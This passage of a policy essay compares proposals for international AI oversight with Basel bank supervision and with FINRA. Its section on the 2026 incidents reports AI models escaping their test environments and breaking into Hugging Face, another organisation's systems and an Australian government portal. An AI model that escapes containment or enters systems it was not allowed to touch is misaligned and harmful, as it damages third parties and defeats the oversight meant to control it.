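In the proposed pilots, one team would attack and another would respond. Scenarios include an insider stealing from a developer's internal agent, a compromised training process and a sudden rise in AI abilities at several companies. Observers would measure how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how long attackers went unnoticed and how many developers adopted the fix. These exercises would test the first layer well but provide little evidence about the second, because a simulated theft cannot show that a model with twice the compute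 at risk does twice the damage.

Mehta lists four ways the comparison with Basel fails. AI ability does not appear on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounts to reconcile. No market continually reprices a developer's risk the way investors reprice a bank's. AI abilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. Finally, a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but no comparable rescue exists once a dangerous model has spread.

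The paper also considers the harsher objection that ratios and buffers without these foundations would look rigorous but give false assurance. Mehta replies that the system copies Basel's function rather than its form, and that pilots can correct the measures or prove them wrong.

The reply works for some of the six mechanisms, such as shutdown plans and expert staff, which would be useful even if every risk score were wrong. It fails for the most important one, capital, which absorbs losses even when supervisors have misjudged the risk. A thousand hours of testing make an accident less likely but absorb none of the damage if one happens. Isolation from networks comes closer to doing what capital does, since it limits how far a failure can spread.

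The effect of capital rules on incentives does carry over to AI, since a developer that took more risk would have to spend more on precautions. That effect is worth having, but it depends much more on accurate measurement than capital does, which AI evaluators lack. It also requires an authority that can insist on the spending, because a voluntary buffer would cost the most to the developer that took it most seriously.

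### Whether a shock must come first

Many people who study Basel conclude that governments cooperate only after a crisis. On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Herstatt Bank at the end of the German business day. Banks abroad had already paid it German marks that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York. The G10 central bank governors set up the Basel Committee within about six months. Skinner's chapter in Microsoft's volume gives similar origins for other bodies. A forum on financial stability followed the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, and governments turned it into the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis.

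This evidence suffers from selection, because nobody cites the shocks that led to no committee. Shocks can also push countries apart. The 2008 financial crisis produced Basel III, but it also led the Federal Reserve to adopt a rule in 2014 requiring foreign banks with large American subsidiaries to put them under a separately capitalised American company. American supervisors had become less willing to rely on the parent bank and its home supervisor.

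Herstatt's failure encouraged cooperation partly because it exposed a gap that no country could close alone. The German authorities chose when to shut the bank, and firms elsewhere lost money because of the timing. Even then, the first result was the Concordat, which divided duties among supervisors. The capital standard came only after a second shock, the Latin American debt crisis. An AI incident would therefore be more likely to produce rules on who must warn whom than a minimum standard for models.

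### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and code for developers (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two models had escaped their test environment and reached the internet. DW reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken out of a test and entered another organisation's systems.

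An earlier breach came to light in September. On 18 June OpenAI's agents had taken information from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, though they did not reach individual medical records. The government learned of this almost three months later (Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised, and on 2 October it disclosed a further intrusion (ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

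The Australian case resembles Herstatt in that a firm based in one country harmed people in another, and the victims' government found out last. The damage was much smaller in Australia. Foreign banks lost money when Herstatt failed, while the information from the portal has since become public anyway.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded by stressing the need for global safeguards (Pearlman, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). But his main practical step was to announce a national regulator on 10 November. It would enforce legislated standards on every frontier developer operating in Australia, with financial penalties that the government has yet to specify. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly, including AI behaviour that conflicts with their intentions (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after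 OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

The prime minister's department reviewed the incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review calls for international cooperation on standards and oversight, alongside regulation with "meaningful consequences". It also recommends staff exchanges with frontier developers and encourages them to set up research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. The Basel Committee's members had less need to attract foreign banks for leverage, because the banks were already in their countries.

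In the United States, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November. Its organisers cited the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents. However, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. Two months after the Hugging Face breach, the White House had asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

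So far the incidents have moved governments more towards national control than towards joint standards. But it is early. Less than five months have passed since OpenAI's announcement, and the G10 governors needed about six. National laws could also help a later agreement. If Australia can require incident reports, it will have information to exchange with other governments. If several countries set different reporting deadlines, developers may ask for a common one. But the Network still has no agreement on which government must warn the others when a model escapes.

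### The brokers' model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) offers another financial model, one without an international committee. It is a private American body that most brokers who deal with the public must join by law. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The SEC, the government's securities regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

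The Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI by July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That report appeared a day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, so the admission cannot have prompted the idea. Officials circulated a draft order to create the body, but the order stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

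In October, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, set out conditions for such a body in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expected the administration's Super Intelligence Force to let the six companies in the White House accord form one. The force's chairman, Jay Clayton, had overseen FINRA when he led the SEC.

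Nguyen's main objection is that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety and judge themselves. He thinks they would measure whether AI can develop itself, how much it can do in fields such as hacking and biology, and how controllable it is. Security officials would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He therefore proposes that a national laboratory or a federally funded research centre help choose the measures, and that hospitals, financial firms and public-interest groups join as a second class of members. If the body rejected their advice, they could complain publicly or to a government overseer.

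These conditions would make disagreements visible, but advisers would still have less power than voting directors. Nguyen notes that FINRA has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board. Membership size also affects funding. If six companies paid equal shares, each would provide 17% of the budget, and losing one could severely weaken the body. With 3,000 equal members, each would provide 0.03%. FINRA can also expel a broker from the business, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary AI body and stay in business.

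Opinions differ on how involved the state should be. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws the opposite lesson from finance and would give self-regulation only a narrow role under public oversight. Gadinis's worry about the White House is reasonable after the events of September, but a standard-setter independent of government can still be influenced by the companies that fund it.

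The US Constitution may settle part of this argument. Kevin Frazier's paper, covered in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), starts from the government's lack of capacity to detect the risks or check the companies' precautions. But courts expect the government to supervise private bodies that exercise public power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could impose real penalties would need supervision by a government agency skilled enough to overrule it.

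CAISI has the most relevant skills but lacks the SEC's legal powers, and the government has other candidates. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for choosing what to measure. Under its plan, the companies would write the standard, an American official would oversee it, and UK AISI could join a forum and give feedback.

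The institutes would be harder to bypass if Congress made CAISI the overseer and let it demand the test records. CAISI could then bring the body's draft standards to the Network before approving them, much as American bank supervisors take part in Basel and write the rules at home. If CAISI had no such role, the Network might finish its own standard when the six companies were already using another one. Its members would then have to persuade the companies to change a test that most of the world's frontier models had already passed.
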